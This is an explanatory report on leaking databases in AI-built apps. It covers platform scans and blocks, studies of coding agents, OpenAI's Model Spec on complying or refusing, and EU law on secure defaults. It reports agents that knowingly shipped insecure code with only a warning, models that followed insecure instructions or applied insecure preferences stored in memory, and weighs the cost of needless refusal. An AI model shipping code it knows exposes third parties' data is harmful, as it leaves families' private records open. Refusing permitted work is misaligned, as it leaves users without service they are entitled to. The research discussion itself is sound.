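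Lovable can automatically repair some common database mistakes while a person builds. Its announcement describes the feature as opt-in, and on most accounts someone has to turn it on. The repairs use credits, the units in which customers pay for the agent's work. Every account also has ten free fixes, each available again 24 hours after it is used. However, a customer needs at least one credit to start any fix, even a free one, so someone who has run out can learn about a critical problem and be unable to have the agent repair it.

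### Who can publish anyway

What happens after the scan finds a critical problem depends on the customer's backend and settings.

| Type of project or account | What happens when a critical problem is unresolved |
|---|---|
| Lovable's built-in backend | A window offers to fix the problem or publish anyway |
| Another backend, such as the customer's own Supabase project | The publishing screen shows the result, and the customer can publish |
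| Any account with the blocking setting on | The customer can't publish |
| New Enterprise account | The blocking setting is on from the start |

Large companies get blocking by default, although they are the most likely to employ someone who understands the warning. The maths tutor gets a warning that she can dismiss. Lovable's *What happens if I publish with critical findings?* advises people who must publish to document the problems and "have a mitigation plan". A software team could do that, but the tutor is unlikely to know what such a plan contains.

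Customers who connect their own Supabase project get the weakest warning. Ganglani notes that Crissy Field left out Lovable's built-in database, so the leaking sites in that study used the kind of backend that doesn't trigger Lovable's extra window. Some sites went online before the automatic scan existed, and the study doesn't show how many owners saw a warning.

Replit's *Project Security Center* describes a similar arrangement, with a scan before publishing and a setting that controls whether critical problems block publication. Replit also checks files for common insecure patterns as its agent changes them, which can catch a mistake before the builder relies on it.

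Supabase's Security Advisor only warns about problems, and its warnings appear in the dashboard, which someone who builds entirely by chatting with an agent may never open.

### Leaks that appear after publication

A check before publication can miss a database table that is made public later. The tutor's pages change only when she publishes a new version, but a new database policy takes effect as soon as the agent runs the command. If a parent later complains that a lesson is missing, the agent may add a policy that gives everyone access to the bookings. If the live site uses the same database, they are exposed immediately, and no check runs until she next publishes.

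Sites that were already live have the same problem. If the tutor published before June 2026 and never changed the site, nothing has triggered the new scan. Companies on Lovable's Business and Enterprise plans have a page that shows the security status of all their projects, including those nobody has checked. Enterprise customers can also schedule regular scans. Someone with a single site on a cheaper plan has to remember to run a scan.

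### Warning, blocking and suspending

A platform that finds an open table can warn the owner, refuse to publish the application, or cut off access if the application is already live.

Warnings are the easiest measure to introduce, but also the easiest to ignore. 404 Media's *Multiple Hackers Warned Anti-Porn App Quittr About Security Issue for Months* describes how at least three people warned the app's makers about a serious problem, including one who explained it to a developer step by step. The makers did not fix it until weeks after journalists had asked for comment several times. They clearly knew about the problem, so a better-worded or more visible warning would not have been enough.

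If the owners of all 9,104 Supabase databases that appear to contain personal data were warned and responded as the Firebase owners did, about 6,900 of the databases would remain open. The comparison is rough because strangers warned the Firebase owners and set no deadline.

A block changes the outcome because the builder can't stop at a version that works but leaks. The invented odds from the earlier example illustrate this. Each attempt has a 20% chance of producing the right policy, a 10% chance of producing an open one and a 70% chance of producing a broken page. Suppose also that a scan detects 80% of open policies and that the tutor acts on 24% of the warnings she sees.

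| What the platform does | Chance that she ends up with an open table | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 3.3 |
| Warns her | 29% | 3.6 |
| Blocks publication | 9% | 4.5 |

The same scan prevents far more leaks when it blocks publication than when it only warns the builder, though blocking requires about one more attempt. The difference depends heavily on how often she follows warnings. If she always followed them, warning and blocking would be equally effective.

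Blocks also stop people who have done nothing wrong. Of the 24,664 Lovable sites that sent database entries to visitors who hadn't logged in, Crissy Field's classifier marked roughly 4,000 as sensitive. A platform that blocked every site with publicly readable data would have stopped about five unmarked sites for each marked one. It would also have stopped the safe version of the tutor's site, where the lesson times are meant to be public.

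She would then need a way to tell the platform that the open table is intentional. Lovable lets people ignore a finding and give a reason, such as "This is intended". But a builder in a hurry could give the same reason for the leaking version. If that were enough to lift a block, builders could dismiss the block as easily as a warning.

A more precise block would depend on what the open table contains. It could allow a list of lesson times but stop a table with names, phone numbers and notes about children. Lovable already detects personal data in published projects but offers those findings only on Enterprise plans. Using them to decide what to block on every plan would protect the people least able to judge the risk themselves. The block would still make mistakes, such as stopping a directory of plumbers' phone numbers that is meant to be public.

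If an owner never returns to a project, the platform can still close its live table by suspending the project, which warnings and blocks can't do. MongoDB's makers couldn't do this on other people's servers, but hosted platforms can. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the US government's record of the Lovable flaw, labels it "Exclusively Hosted Service", meaning customers don't run copies of Lovable themselves.

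Taking a site's pages offline may not protect its data, however. If Lovable removed the tutor's pages, anyone who had copied the address and public key of her Supabase database could still query it. Someone has to block all access to the table itself. Supabase has a command that would do this and leave the rest of her site online, but parents would see an error or a blank calendar instead of the bookings.

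Even this limited suspension can do harm. Thirty families could tolerate going back to text messages for a few days, but patients or people who need a consulate could lose a service they depend on. The platform should therefore have stronger evidence for a suspension than for a warning. It could request a few database rows as a stranger would and confirm that they contain private data. Lovable already offers tests by the security company Aikido that confirm each problem with a real attack, though customers pay for them separately.

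A deadline reduces the harm, and Firebase already sets one by ending test mode. That deadline prompted the FlutterFlow user to look for help, but the user could also have met it with a rule that let everyone in. The platform therefore has to test again after the owner reports a fix, because the fix may fail, as Linkable's did.

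## Whether a coding agent should comply, warn, fix or refuse

A platform can test a site only after an agent has built it, but the agent can act earlier, when it receives the request that would open the data. Suppose the tutor's calendar is blank because no policy lets her see the bookings, and she types, "Turn off the security rule so my app works." The agent can comply, comply and warn her, fix the page without turning off the rule, or refuse. More often, the user doesn't mention security, and the agent has to decide unprompted whether to add a protection.

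### Giving agents a second chance at 70 flaws

Deng and colleagues tested that unprompted decision in their replay experiment by having an agent repeat the tasks that had produced 70 of the flaws in their audit. The 70 flaws covered every cause except invented technical details, which are hard to reproduce. No prompt mentioned the security problem. They ran each task three times under each of eight configurations, for a total of 1,680 runs.

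The same or a similar flaw returned in 434 runs (25.8%). The table shows the rates overall and for the two causes that matter most to someone like the tutor.

| Configuration | All flaws (210 runs each) | Security rules nobody stated (66 runs) | Fixes that weakened a protection (27 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: GPT-5.6 Terra, short non-expert prompt | 25.7% | 24.2% | 48.1% |
| Security instructions added to the harness | 11.9% | 9.1% | 25.9% |
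| Prompt says "ready for production" | 11.0% | 6.1% | 25.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% | 24.2% | 33.3% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 24.2% | 40.7% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 45.7% | 36.4% | 55.6% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% | 40.9% | 40.7% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% | 24.2% | 37.0% |

The tutor's request belongs in the last column, which covers tasks where a protection blocks something the agent has to get working. At baseline, the flaw came back in almost half of those runs. The column covers only nine flaws, so its smaller differences could be due to chance, but no configuration brought the rate below a quarter.

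The phrase "ready for production" worked about as well as a set of security instructions, even though it mentions no specific protection. The agents may have treated the short prompt as a request for a prototype and left out work they would have done for a live site. If so, an app builder could itself tell the agent that the app may go live, since its customer can press "publish" at any moment.

Deng and colleagues advise people not to supply technical details they don't fully understand, because detailed technical prompts seem to make agents too literal. "Turn off the security rule" is such a detail. The tutor wants to see her bookings, but she has asked for a specific way of doing it, and an agent that takes her literally will turn off the rule.

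### Recognising a risk and shipping it anyway

The researchers also read the agents' working notes in the 434 failed runs. In 90 of them (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning, code comment or recommendation instead of a fix. Deng and colleagues call this the awareness-action gap.

The 20.7% is a share of the failures. It does not show how often agents ignore the risks they notice, because the researchers did not count the runs in which an agent noticed a risk and dealt with it. The other 344 failures matter more for deciding what agents should do. The notes from those runs contain no sign that the agent saw the problem, so requiring agents to report every risk they notice would have changed nothing.

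Agents find many more of their own mistakes when asked to review their work. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested five leading agents on C and C++ projects and compared their security scores when the surrounding code was secure and when it was insecure. The gap ranged from 25% to 49%, because the agents copied the insecure patterns around them. Telling them to follow the project's conventions widened the gap to between 39% and 55%. Generic security reminders and warnings against copying bugs left gaps of 11% to 32%. But when the agents later reviewed their code, they identified the flaws they had introduced in 69.9% of reviews on average.

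That seems to conflict with the replay experiment, where asking the agent to review its changes barely helped. The difference in prompts may explain this, since an agent given a general request to check its work can stop after confirming that the feature runs. The programming languages and the kinds of flaw also differed.

Deng and colleagues want the harness to block unresolved risks. It could, for example, refuse to mark a task as finished while a risk the agent has noted is still in the code. By a rough calculation, if a block had turned a fifth of the baseline failures into repairs, the flaw would still have returned in about 20% of runs. If a separate security review had caught 69.9% of the flaws and the agent had repaired them all, the rate would have been about 8%. The 8% figure uses a detection rate from different software and assumes that every repair works. Still, requiring a security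 review looks considerably more valuable than requiring a response only to the risks the agent mentions.

### When the user asks for the insecure version

Nobody appears to have published separate rates for how often late-2026 models refuse, warn or quietly fix the problem when a user explicitly asks them to deploy something insecure. Two experiments come close to measuring this.

Four of the 70 replayed flaws originally came from insecure instructions. These flaws came back in none of 12 runs with the security instructions, one at baseline, three with the "ready for production" prompt, four with the stronger model, seven with the detailed prompt and eight with the weaker model. Twelve runs are too few to rank the configurations, but the gap between zero and eight is large enough to show that whether an agent follows an insecure instruction depends heavily on the model and on what else it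 reads.

The other experiment measured warnings. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, gave ChatGPT and Gemini 100 security-sensitive programming tasks, three times each. In one condition, the user said nothing about security. In another, the user's message included a preference for an insecure method "for ease of debugging". In a third, the system had stored that preference in long-term memory during an earlier conversation. The shares below are calculated from their published rates.

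| System and condition | Insecure, no warning | Insecure, with a warning | No flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no preference stated | 41% | 12% | 47% |
| ChatGPT, preference in the message | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| ChatGPT, preference in memory | 46% | 18% | 36% |
| Gemini, no preference stated | 47% | 8% | 45% |
| Gemini, preference in the message | 26% | 36% | 38% |
| Gemini, preference in memory | 60% | 11% | 30% |

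When prompts openly asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the insecure method, the code was slightly worse and warnings were several times more common. The models mostly complied and warned, but sometimes they overrode the user. In one task, the user preferred a simple comparison that can leak information about a secret signature. GPT-4o mentioned the preference in a comment but used the safe method. The tests took place in the summer of 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems.

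The memory results point to a problem that newer models could still have. If the tutor says "leave security off while I'm testing" and the system stores that as a preference, it may apply the preference to her live site months later, and the figures suggest that it would then be much less likely to warn her. Chen and colleagues found that a filter on stored memories caught every risky entry they tried. Adding a security requirement to each request also helped, but in some settings it reduced the share of programs that worked by up to 15.9 percentage points.

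### Whether a warning changes what people do

Programmers often act on a security warning if it reaches them while they work and tells them what to do instead. Gorski and colleagues built security advice into a programming tool and tested it in a controlled experiment with 53 participants. *The Impact of Developer Experience in Using Java Cryptography* (2019) reports that the advice considerably helped 73% of participants write more secure code. That presumably means 73% of those who saw the advice, since a controlled experiment withholds it from some people. *CRYLOGGER* (2020) describes later work by Fischer and colleagues in which nudges significantly improved programmers' decisions about encryption.

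Participants in such studies could read code and follow the advice. A warning to "use this function instead" gives a programmer most of the repair. The tutor cannot make that change herself, so she would get much of the benefit these experiments found in warnings only if the agent made it for her.

Warnings also become less effective when too many of them are wrong. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023), a review of tools that detect misused security functions, notes that many of the misuses the tools report are in test code, archived code or parts of a program unrelated to security. It recommends that tools distinguish such code from sensitive code and demonstrate a concrete attack.

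The second recommendation suits people who cannot judge a technical message. "Row-level security is disabled on public.bookings" means nothing to the tutor. An agent could instead open her site as a stranger would, request the table and show her the first row it gets back, which contains a parent's name, a phone number and "dyslexic, panics in exams". She would not need training to see the problem. The demonstration also protects her from a false alarm, because if the table held only free lesson times, she would see that nothing private was exposed.

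Even someone who understands a warning may think someone else should act on it. Naiakshina and colleagues cite research in which people with IT skills rejected security advice for reasons that included handing the responsibility to others. A person who pays an app builder to handle the technical side has more reason than most to leave security to others. Researchers have yet to test directly whether non-programmers change their plans after an agent shows them what a stranger can read, and the experiment would be simple to run with invented data.

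### What OpenAI's rules ask of its models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a new edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The edition gives the model reasons to follow the tutor's instructions, to look beyond their literal wording, and to consider the parents.

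Respect for her choices is a reason not to overrule her. The new edition warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the position as warning someone about to do something foolish, then letting them do it.

But the model should also consider more than the literal instruction. Mowshowitz says it should check with the user when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection, and offer safer alternatives as needed. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The tutor would surely not endorse her request if she knew what it did, so on this reading the agent should at least ask. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives a similar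 example from the Spec, in which an agent that automatically pays bills stops to ask when a payee's bank details have changed.

The values of minimising harm and acting with care cover the parents' interests. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions, consider the circumstances of those affected and follow relevant professional norms. A competent developer would not open up access to a table of children's learning difficulties just to fix a client's blank page, and professional norms would support that decision.

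Mowshowitz notes that the highest level of rules, which users cannot override, now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information". If that covers an access rule the model writes, the tutor has no authority to order the exposure. OpenAI may instead have been thinking of a model that reveals someone's details in its answers. However, the same edition moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects down to a level that a user can explicitly override. Exposing the bookings is a side effect of making the tutor's page work, so the rules might allow the model to comply if a user said "I don't care about the side effects".

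Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The tutor's request is a difficult case, because her wishes, her interests and the interests of people outside the conversation all differ. In the previous edition, OpenAI (2025) wrote more bluntly that the model should obey users and developers except in specific categories that require refusal or a "safe completion". Mowshowitz considers the two editions similar in practice.

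A published rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. It reports that recent GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance in its own tests, but those tests covered only text conversations, not the agent work in which a database rule gets turned off.

Anthropic takes a different approach in its constitution for Claude, which Mowshowitz describes as emphasising character and virtue over rules of action. In the tutor's case, the model would probably rely more on its own judgment of what a conscientious developer would do.

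### The argument for refusing

The people whose data would leak are not in the conversation. Thirty families gave the tutor their phone numbers so she could arrange lessons, and none of them agreed to let strangers read notes about their children. She can accept a risk to herself, but she can't accept one for them. An agent that runs the command also itself exposes the data, so "the customer asked for it" is a weaker excuse for the agent than for the maker of a passive tool.

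The consent argument holds for the tutor's bookings even though people routinely delegate such decisions, because they delegate them for a purpose. Patients leave the choice of software to their clinic, and parents let the tutor decide how to keep her calendar. Choosing a database helps her arrange lessons, but opening it to the whole internet doesn't. The argument doesn't apply to a shop's catalogue, which contains nothing that anyone expected to stay private.

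People who argue that many open settings are legitimate usually cite the catalogue. An agent that refused every request to open a table would also block announcement feeds, price lists and directories. However, letting everyone read a table hardly ever requires turning the security rule off. A policy that lets everyone read and only the owner edit gives the shop all it needs. The agent should therefore set up that policy rather than refuse to publish the catalogue or take the request literally.

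Opponents of refusal also expect refused users to switch to an agent that complies, and the data to leak anyway. Many compliant alternatives exist. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) found that ten freely downloadable models mostly followed insecure instructions in the surrounding code.

Refusing still prevents some leaks even if some users switch to a tool that complies. Nobody has measured how many switch, but if 40% did, refusal would prevent 60% of the leaks. It is more useful to compare refusal with attempting a safe repair. In the replay experiment, even with security instructions, the flaw returned in 25.9% of the runs where an agent had to fix something and a protection was in the way. If repairs failed at that rate in practice, refusal would leave fewer leaks only if fewer than about a quarter of the refused users switched. The true failure rate is probably lower, because the researchers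 chose flaws that an AI had already introduced once. A repair also leaves the user with a working site.

A third objection is that the agent can't see who is typing, and the same nine words can come from a student experimenting with invented data or from a clinic's receptionist. But the agent can often see other evidence. The database's address shows whether it runs on the user's computer, the column names suggest whether it will hold patient or product records, and the hosting settings show whether a public site uses it. This evidence can't tell the agent whether "Anna Keller" is a real patient. The agent should put little weight on a comment in the project that says "demo only", because comments stay in the code after a demo goes live.

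If a coding agent decides whether to refuse based on the user's stated purpose, running a command after "this is just a test" but not after "this is for my clinic", people will soon learn to say it's a test.

A rule about refusals would affect few leaks, because it would apply only when someone asks for something insecure. In the audit, far more flaws came from missing protections that nobody had mentioned than from insecure instructions, though the researchers generally couldn't see requests made in chat.

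### Building the safe version, asking, or blocking the launch

The simplest middle course is for the agent to build the secure version without being asked. It treats "turn off the security rule so my app works" as a request for a working app, finds out why the page is blank, and writes the missing policy. If it then explains the change in a sentence, the tutor can still object, which addresses much of the concern about paternalism.

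Recent models can already avoid some well-known mistakes without a reminder. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) examined 16 pieces of work by three Claude models. The researchers first searched for public access settings, weakly protected passwords, keys written into the code and personal data in logs, and found none. Their scoring tool raised ten alarms, all of them false. Several were set off by code that protected against the problem the tool was checking for. When the researchers checked for a longer list of problems, they did find insecure code, the worst of which was a debugging mode that could have let a stranger run commands on the server.

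In another finding, a configuration file saved a final copy of the database before deletion only if the environment was set to "production", and the default was "development". A builder who never changed that setting could delete a live database and have no copy. An agent that skips protections for test projects should therefore treat a project as live when its status is unclear.

The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes studies in which automatic repair of server configurations fixed many problems but introduced new ones. It also covers systems that assemble configurations from modules an organisation has approved in advance. An app builder could similarly offer tested access policies, such as "everyone can read", "each user sees their own rows" and "staff see everything". The agent would then choose a policy instead of writing one, so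 it would have fewer chances to make a mistake.

The agent still has to choose the right access policy, and often only the builder knows which that is. The agent can find out by asking the tutor about something she knows, such as "Who should be able to see the bookings?" If she answers "me, and each parent their own", she has specified the correct policy, even though she has never heard of access policies. Agents more commonly ask for confirmation, as in "This will disable row-level security. Continue?" The tutor will click "yes", because she doesn't understand the question and "no" leaves her calendar blank.

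The tutor can also confirm only on her own behalf, however well the agent explains the danger. If she understands that strangers will read the notes and tells the agent to go ahead, she becomes more responsible, but the parents are just as exposed. Informed confirmation therefore suits decisions that mainly affect the person who confirms.

The last option is to let people build whatever they like and block only the deployment of an open table with real personal data. Software teams use a similar check, called admission control, which rejects a configuration when someone tries to deploy it. This approach doesn't restrict students and experimenters, and it applies at the point where other people could be harmed.

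A check for real data can run too early. When the clinic launches its site, the patients' table is empty, and the first patients arrive the next morning. Either the agent has to judge the table by what its columns are for, or the harness has to test again once rows appear. The agent also controls only the deployments it carries out itself, so if users can publish by pressing a button in the app builder, the platform needs its own check as well.

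### One request in three settings

The request "turn off the security rule so my app works" could come from a student with made-up data on a laptop, a shop with a public catalogue, or a clinic with patients' records.

| What the agent does | Local test | Public catalogue | Clinic's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Page works, nobody exposed | Page works, but strangers may be able to change prices | Page works, strangers can read the records |
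| Complies and warns | The same, plus a warning the student can ignore | The same, unless the owner acts on the warning | The same, unless the clinic acts on the warning |
| Keeps the rule on and repairs the page | Page works, after some extra effort | Everyone can read, only the owner can edit | Staff see what they need, if the agent knows who they are |
| Asks who should see the data | One unnecessary question | "Everyone" leads to a read-only policy | "The doctors and reception" leads to a staff policy |
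| Blocks launch with open personal data | No effect | No effect, unless the check mistakes public details for private ones | Building continues, launch waits for a safe policy |
| Refuses and stops | Student stuck for no benefit | Shop stuck for no benefit | Records protected, clinic has no working page |

Complying is reasonable for the local test if the change stays on the laptop, but agents often record such a change as a migration, which will also turn off row-level security on the live database when someone applies it there. To avoid this, the agent can run the command once without recording it, or keep row-level security on and load a policy for a test user. It should also not save the instruction as a lasting preference.

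Turning off row-level security is risky even for the catalogue, which the shop wants everyone to see, because row-level security also limits who can add, change and delete rows. On a Supabase table that still has the old automatic grants, turning it off would let any visitor set the price of a bicycle to one euro. A warning that "anyone will be able to read this data" would leave out this risk, and the owner would rightly dismiss the warning. The agent can fully meet the request by keeping row-level security on and adding a policy that allows only reading. It should first check for columns that customers aren't supposed to see, such as what the shop pays its suppliers.

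For the clinic, the agent should refuse to run the command on the live database, even if the receptionist insists and says she understands, but it can carry on with the rest of the job. It can ask who works there, write a policy that admits those accounts, then request the table as a logged-out stranger and as an ordinary patient to check that neither gets anyone else's records. If the receptionist needs something to show the doctors that afternoon, the agent can set up a second database with invented patients and turn the rule off there.

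## Whom law and policy make responsible for secure defaults

Since 2023, several governments have argued that the makers of software, rather than its users, should be responsible for keeping it secure. AI app builders blur that distinction, because the tutor is both a user of the app builder and the maker of the site that her pupils' parents use. When binding rules apply to such a site at all, they mostly make her responsible.

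### Moving the burden from users to makers

In April 2023 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published its Secure by Design guidance with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries. They asked software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to ship products with protections already on. They also suggested replacing "hardening guides", which list the settings a customer should tighten, with "loosening guides", which explain the risk of relaxing secure defaults. Supabase's instruction to turn on row-level security after creating a table with SQL is a hardening step, while its 2026 commands for restoring the automatic grants belong in a loosening guide.

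CISA compares Secure by Design to car safety in the 1960s, when seatbelts and crumple zones saved more lives than better responses to accidents. But the United States required seatbelts in new cars from 1968, and Secure by Design was voluntary from the start. TechCentral.ie describes it as the Biden administration's attempt to shift the burden to technology companies without regulating them.

In May 2024 CISA added a pledge with seven goals, covering topics such as default passwords and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Nearly 70 companies signed at first, according to ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program*. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) reports 367 signatories by June 2026. The list kept growing after the programme's leaders resigned in 2025, although TechCentral.ie said their departure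 left the programme's future uncertain.

A company's signature on CISA's pledge is weak evidence about its products' defaults, because CISA lets each company decide how to meet a goal and how to demonstrate it. A company may also start with only some of its products. ITPro noted that the goals are not legally binding and that CISA would have little recourse if a company met only the ones it liked. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects the companies' own accounts of their progress, which CISA does not endorse. Nobody appears to have independently counted how many signatories changed a default. A researcher could do so by comparing each product's starting settings before and after its maker signed.

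Even full compliance with the pledge might not have protected the tutor's bookings. One goal targets default passwords, but a stranger needs no password to read a table that Supabase's automatic grants have opened. Another goal is to reduce a whole class of vulnerability, but each company chooses the class, and a backend company might not choose missing access checks.

### What security agencies ask of AI coding tools

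On 24 March 2026, Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a speech that vibe coding could improve on hand-written software, which is "consistently vulnerable", provided that companies design and train the tools not to introduce flaws. The same day, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote that AI-generated code currently poses intolerable risks for many organisations.

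According to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, Chismon recommends that models write safe code without being asked, that fixed rules limit what the code can do, and that hosting platforms contain the damage from bad code. These recommendations are addressed to companies that can act for all their customers at once, but the NCSC has no power to make them comply.

The agency also expects more organisations to build their own software instead of subscribing to it. The Record notes that subscriptions had moved maintenance and security to the vendor. A tutor who replaces a ready-made booking service with her own AI-built site takes on that work, usually without knowing it. Vibe coding can therefore shift responsibility from vendors to their customers, which is the opposite of what Secure by Design is meant to do.

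The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued its own guidance, *Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)*, in October 2026. It is for anyone in an organisation who uses or oversees vibe coding, including the people responsible for enterprise architecture, compliance and data security. The tutor has all of these roles in her business.

### A sole trader's leak

To see whom the binding rules apply to, suppose the tutor is a sole trader in Ireland who publishes her booking site in January 2027. Her hosted backend automatically grants visitors access to new tables, and her AI agent never turns on row-level security. In March someone copies all thirty bookings and posts the notes about the children in a local parents' group.

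The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) contains the most direct legal requirement for secure defaults. It requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements", broadly hardware and software that connect to a device or network, to supply those products with a secure default configuration. A manufacturer can agree to an exception only with a business customer, and only for a tailor-made product.

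Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The default configuration rule will not apply to products already on the market in December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later, so the act, like Supabase's change to its grants, leaves many older systems as they are.

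The tutor's site would probably be outside the act even if she published it later. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* introduced guidance on the act's scope in July 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under this guidance, the act covers an app that people download, but not a web application they reach only through a browser, unless the web application supports the functionality of a covered product. The guidance isn't binding, so a court could disagree.

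The hosted backend is also outside the act when it serves only such a site. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software that runs remotely regularly falls outside it. The act's preamble refers instead to another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, which covers medium-sized and larger cloud companies. NIS2 requires those companies to manage the risks to the systems behind their services, but it does not directly require a secure default configuration, as the act does. Neither law therefore directly requires such a backend to set secure default permissions on a customer's new table.

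The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that an industry coalition has the opposite concern, that cloud services could face duplicate duties under both laws. Both problems can exist, because the duties overlap when a manufacturer's cloud service supports a product that people install, and the gap appears when people use only a browser.

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* records a 2026 amendment, applicable since 2 August, that aligns the cybersecurity requirement in the EU's AI Act with the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act's requirement applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so even after the amendment it would not ordinarily cover a booking site or a general coding model.

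### The same bookings in a phone app

The result changes if the tutor asks for a phone app in 2028 and parents install it, even with the same backend and an identical table. The app is a product, and she is probably its manufacturer. Addleshaw Goddard notes that someone who assembles components into a new product and markets it under their own name is the manufacturer of the whole, even if other companies made every component.

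A manufacturer can supply a product commercially without charging for it, for example to make money from other services. Her app is free, but it exists to manage paid lessons. CMS, another law firm, also counts people who market a free product under their own name as manufacturers.

As the app's manufacturer, the tutor would have duties that she mostly does not know how to carry out. She would have to assess the app's cybersecurity risks, keep a list of its components, test it regularly and report exploited vulnerabilities. She would also have to handle its vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people could be expected to stop using it sooner.

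The act can treat a remote database as part of the product only if the manufacturer, or someone acting for it, designed the service. The table and access rules that the agent wrote for the tutor arguably meet that condition, while the backend company's platform does not. The tutor could therefore be responsible for the secure default configuration of a table whose starting permissions another company chose.

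Under the act, authorities must consider a company's size when setting a fine, and they cannot fine a micro or small enterprise for missing the first reporting deadline. This reduces what the tutor might pay, but she still lacks the skill to find the open table.

The act may apply to a model's developer if it offers a coding agent that people install on their own computers, because that agent is a product. The developer would have to secure the agent's default configuration and tell users about foreseeable uses that may create significant risks. A regulator could read the duty to inform users as requiring a warning that generated code may lack access checks. It is much less clear that the act requires the generated application to be secure.

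### Data protection by default

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does cover the tutor's browser-based site. Article 25 requires that, by default, personal data not be accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. The parents did nothing to make their bookings public, so an open table is almost exactly what the article prohibits.

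However, Article 25 binds only the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which here is the tutor. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal and household activities doesn't cover her because she is running a business. The regulation's preamble says only that software makers should be encouraged to take data protection into account. In their joint guidelines on Article 25, the EU's data protection authorities expect a controller who uses ready-made software to assess it and switch off functions that don't suit the purpose, which leaves the tutor to secure the software herself, as a hardening guide would.

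The backend company is a "processor" because it handles data on the tutor's behalf, and the app builder is one too if it hosts the bookings. Article 32 requires both processors and controllers to take security measures appropriate to the risk. The parents could argue that giving strangers access by default was never appropriate on a service whose customers often can't check who has access. The company could answer that it supplied row-level security and explained how to turn it on. Courts do not appear to have settled whether that is enough for a hosted backend.

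The model's developer is neither a controller nor a processor of the bookings if it never handles them. If the tutor pastes a parent's details into the chat, the developer may become a processor of those details, but that would not make it responsible for the table.

Once the tutor learns of the leak, she has 72 hours to notify Ireland's Data Protection Commission. She must also tell the parents if the leak puts them at high risk, which publishing notes about their children surely does. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes a plan to simplify breach reports and create a single place to submit them. The plan would save her some paperwork, but she would still depend on someone else to tell her that the table was open.

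The parents can claim compensation from the tutor for distress as well as financial loss. A processor has to pay only if it broke its own duties or went against the controller's lawful instructions. If the tutor and the backend company are both responsible, a parent can collect the full amount from either one, which can then recover the other's share. The parents know the tutor and may never have heard of the backend company, so they would probably claim against her first. To recover anything from the company, she would then have to prove a technical case against it.

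The fine for breaking Article 25 can reach €10 million, or 2% of a company's turnover if that is higher. But fines have to be proportionate, so a sole trader with thirty clients is more likely to receive a reprimand or an order to fix the site.

### Product liability and default passwords

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to hold the companies behind the site liable. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it would cover the tutor's site but not the many applications already online. The directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it through the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a contract can't exclude the liability.

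But the directive compensates only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. Its preamble states that a privacy infringement alone does not trigger liability, so a parent whose phone number became public would have no claim under it. A child who developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder after classmates read the notes might have one, but the family would have to show that a defect caused the disorder. The tutor might also count as the site's manufacturer, and the backend company as the maker of a defective component.

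Laws against default passwords make the manufacturer responsible, but they apply to physical devices. The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act concerns smart devices, according to ITPro, and California's law, in force since 2020, covers connected devices. The VPS.org template gave every new Supabase installation the password "postgres", which is the kind of default these laws prohibit, but they don't cover it because it is software on a rented server.

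Lawmakers could still copy the form of these bans. The rule "every device needs its own password" is short, anyone can test whether a device complies, and the maker has to comply before the customer does anything. An equivalent rule for hosted backends would require every new table to block public access until someone deliberately allows it.

| Rule | Hosted backend | App builder | Model's developer | The tutor |
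|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, browser-only site | No | No | No | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, phone app | Probably not, if another company designed it | Probably not for a customer's app | Only for tools that users install | Probably, as manufacturer |
| NIS2 | Yes, from medium size | Yes, from medium size | If it provides cloud services | No |
| GDPR Article 25 | No | No | No | Yes |
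| GDPR Article 32 | Yes, as processor | If it handles the bookings | If it handles the bookings | Yes |
| Product Liability Directive | Possibly, but not for loss of privacy alone | The same | The same | The same |
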